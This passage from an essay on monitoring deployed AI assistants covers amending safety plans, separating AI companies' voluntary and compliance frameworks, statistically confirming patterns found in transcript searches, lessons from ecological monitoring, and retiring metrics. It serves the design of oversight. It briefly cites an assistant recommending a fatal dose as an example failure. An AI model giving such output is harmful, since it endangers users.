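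Companies may also limit the rule's reach by keeping two documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code. It described the Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices beyond what the law requires, as the foundation. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If the legal duty applies only to the compliance document, a company can change its more ambitious promises without having to explain the change under California law. Both companies have so far explained major changes anyway.

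All this supports the objection that amendments are a loophole, because a developer can follow every procedure and still remove whatever constrains it. Publishing the changes makes this visible but doesn't prevent it. Delaying any change that loosens the plan by 90 days would do more, because the developer couldn't use it to allow next week's release. The drawback is that a metric staff may rightly consider faulty would keep raising alarms for three more months. For the harassment grader that would be tolerable, because the worst outcome is a few unnecessary investigations.

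### Turning a discovery into a metric

Other amendments add a pattern that an open-ended search has found. To check whether the pattern is due to chance, the developer can search one part of the data and test for the pattern in another.

Suppose the assistant's developer draws 200,000 replies from the month after an update. The procedure could go like this:

1. Someone outside the search team splits the replies into two halves at random and locks one away. All the replies to one user go into the same half, so that a single unusual user can't create the same pattern in both.
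2. The search team reads the open half with whatever tools it likes and finds 40 patterns that seem more common than before the update.
3. For each pattern, the team writes instructions for a grader, measures the normal rate on stored replies from before the update, and registers a threshold.
4. The outsider runs the 40 graders once on the locked half.
5. The patterns that cross their thresholds join the plan, with the grader frozen and an action and a responsible person attached.

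The thresholds have to allow for 40 tests. Sharing a 5% risk of any false confirmation equally among them gives each pattern 0.125%.

For a pattern that normally occurs 20 times in 100,000 replies and has doubled to 40, the table shows the disadvantage of searching first and naming the pattern later.

| Test | Threshold | Chance of missing the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern named in advance, all 200,000 replies | 52 | Under 0.1% |
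| Locked half, one pattern | 29 | 3% |
| Locked half, risk divided among 40 patterns | 36 | 24% |

Testing 40 patterns, rather than halving the data, causes most of the loss, but the strict test also confirms far fewer false patterns. If ten of the 40 patterns had really doubled and the other 30 were noise, the strict test would confirm between seven and eight real ones on average and almost never a false one. The looser threshold of 29 would confirm nearly all ten, plus about one false pattern.

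Since the assistant produces millions of replies, its developer can recover most of the lost sensitivity by grading a larger locked sample. This works less well for rare patterns. If a pattern normally occurs once in 100,000 replies, the strict test would detect a doubling of that rate less than 2% of the time, and even a million locked replies would raise this only to 36%.

Some discoveries don't need the test. One transcript in which the assistant recommends a fatal dose proves that this can happen, and the developer should act on it at once. Claims that something has become more common need statistics. Random halves of the same month's data also cover the same news, so a real pattern caused by an election will appear in both halves but might not last.

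The developer should also base the new metric's alarm threshold on the old rate of 20, because a threshold based on 40 would mean treating a fault as normal.

### The dispute in ecology

Ecologists have argued for decades about whether to fund surveillance monitoring, which counts many species in case something turns up, without testing specific ideas. Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, contrast it with targeted monitoring, which tests specific ideas about how a population responds to management.

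Nichols and Williams's main example is the management of mallard hunting in North America. In 1995 officials gave equal weight to four models of how hunting and breeding affect the number of ducks. Each spring they compare a survey with each model's prediction, give more weight to the models that predicted well, and use the updated weights to set hunting rules. If the survey result were twice as probable under one model as under each of the others, that model's weight would rise from 25% to 40%. Every survey therefore helps officials set the rules. With surveillance, Nichols and Williams argue, managers may wait years for a statistically significant decline before considering what to do.

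They concede that surveillance revealed unexpected declines in British farmland birds, but reply that no programme can be sure of catching surprises and that targeted surveys find some as a by-product. The duck survey, for instance, revealed a decline in pintails.

In 2009, David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens proposed a compromise they called adaptive monitoring. A programme starts from specific questions and may change them as it learns, provided the changes don't break its long-term record. They accused large programmes in Canada and Brazil of collecting data first and looking for questions later. Haughland, Hero and colleagues, several of whom worked on those programmes, answered in *Planning forwards* (2010) that standardized records of many species let scientists answer questions that arise later, and that separate small studies can't reveal how several human pressures add up. Lindenmayer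 and Likens replied that such passive monitoring may show that things are getting worse but makes it very hard to learn why.

AI developers can avoid part of this dispute. A developer that stores a random sample of replies every week can apply a new grader to last year's replies, whereas nobody can go back and count a bird that everyone ignored in 1990. The sample is then the record to protect, because changing how it is drawn does more damage than changing any one metric. Privacy rules will limit how long the developer can keep the replies.

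Old records have been most useful for confirming what somebody else noticed. *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (Wintle, Runge and Bekessy, 2010) describes roadside surveys in Tasmania dating back to 1975. When a facial tumour disease appeared in Tasmanian devils, researchers used these surveys to link it to a fall in their numbers without waiting for a new study. In the United States, property owners first noticed a new disease in bats, and routine counts then showed how far it had spread.

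Wintle and colleagues also built a model for dividing a budget. Let *R* be the benefit of managing a known problem well, *C* the cost of an undetected surprise and *f* the probability that one occurs. Spending everything on surveillance beats spending everything on targeted monitoring only if

*p*₂ − *p*₁ > (*R* / *fC*) × (*q*₁ − *q*₂),

where *p*₂ and *p*₁ are the chances that surveillance and targeted monitoring detect the surprise, and *q*₂ and *q*₁ are their chances of delivering the known benefit. Suppose an unforeseen failure of the assistant costs 50 times as much as good management of the known ones is worth, and has a 20% chance of happening in a year. Then *R*/*fC* is 0.1. If fixed metrics are 60 percentage points better at the known job, search has to be more than six points better at finding surprises.

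In the researchers' example of a threatened insect, the best division of $100,000 gives 57% to targeted monitoring and the rest to surveillance. If the budget is below about $70,000, all of it should go to targeted monitoring. The example supports searching for surprises less than the 57% split suggests. The expected loss from surprises is only one colony, and surveillance has at most about a 5% chance of detecting them, so discovery adds no more than 0.05 colonies. Nearly all the benefit of the mixed budget comes from surveillance helping with the known problem. The formula is more useful than the 57% figure because it shows which numbers a developer would have to defend. Wintle and colleagues suggest estimating the frequency of surprises from past ones, and a developer could similarly count the failures each year that no metric covered.

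### Retiring metrics and protecting the search budget

A monitoring plan becomes unmanageable if the developer only ever adds metrics to it. Eight new metrics, each with a 5% weekly chance of a false alarm, would add about 21 false alarms a year, and investigating them would leave staff less time for other work. The developer therefore needs a way to retire metrics without hiding bad news.

A developer could allow a metric to be retired only after a year without a confirmed problem, announce the retirement a quarter ahead and publish the final figures. Afterwards it could run the frozen grader on a stored sample every few months, at a fraction of the cost, and restore the metric if the rate had risen. It should need independent approval to retire a metric that is close to triggering an action. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed approval to remove persuasion, because its recent models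 had already reached "medium", then the highest level at which it would release a model. OpenAI promised instead to restrict political uses in its terms of service and watch for violations, but that gives outsiders no score to compare with the old one.

Search also needs protection, because if only the fixed metrics bind the developer, managers who must save money will cut the search first. Outsiders will notice if a harassment count is missing, but not if transcripts go unread. Monitoring can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute overhead.

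A developer can promise to put a set amount of effort into a search, even though it can't promise what the search will find. The assistant's plan might reserve a fifth of the monitoring budget for search and require any budget cut to reduce search and the rest of monitoring by the same proportion. Each quarter the developer would publish how many transcripts people read, how many leads they opened and why they closed each one, much as European drug regulators record their reasons for closing a signal.

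Staff could meet a quota of review hours by skimming transcripts, so the report should also include the share of deliberately planted faults they found. If that share fell from 60% to 20% while the hours stayed the same, outsiders would know that staff were no longer searching carefully.
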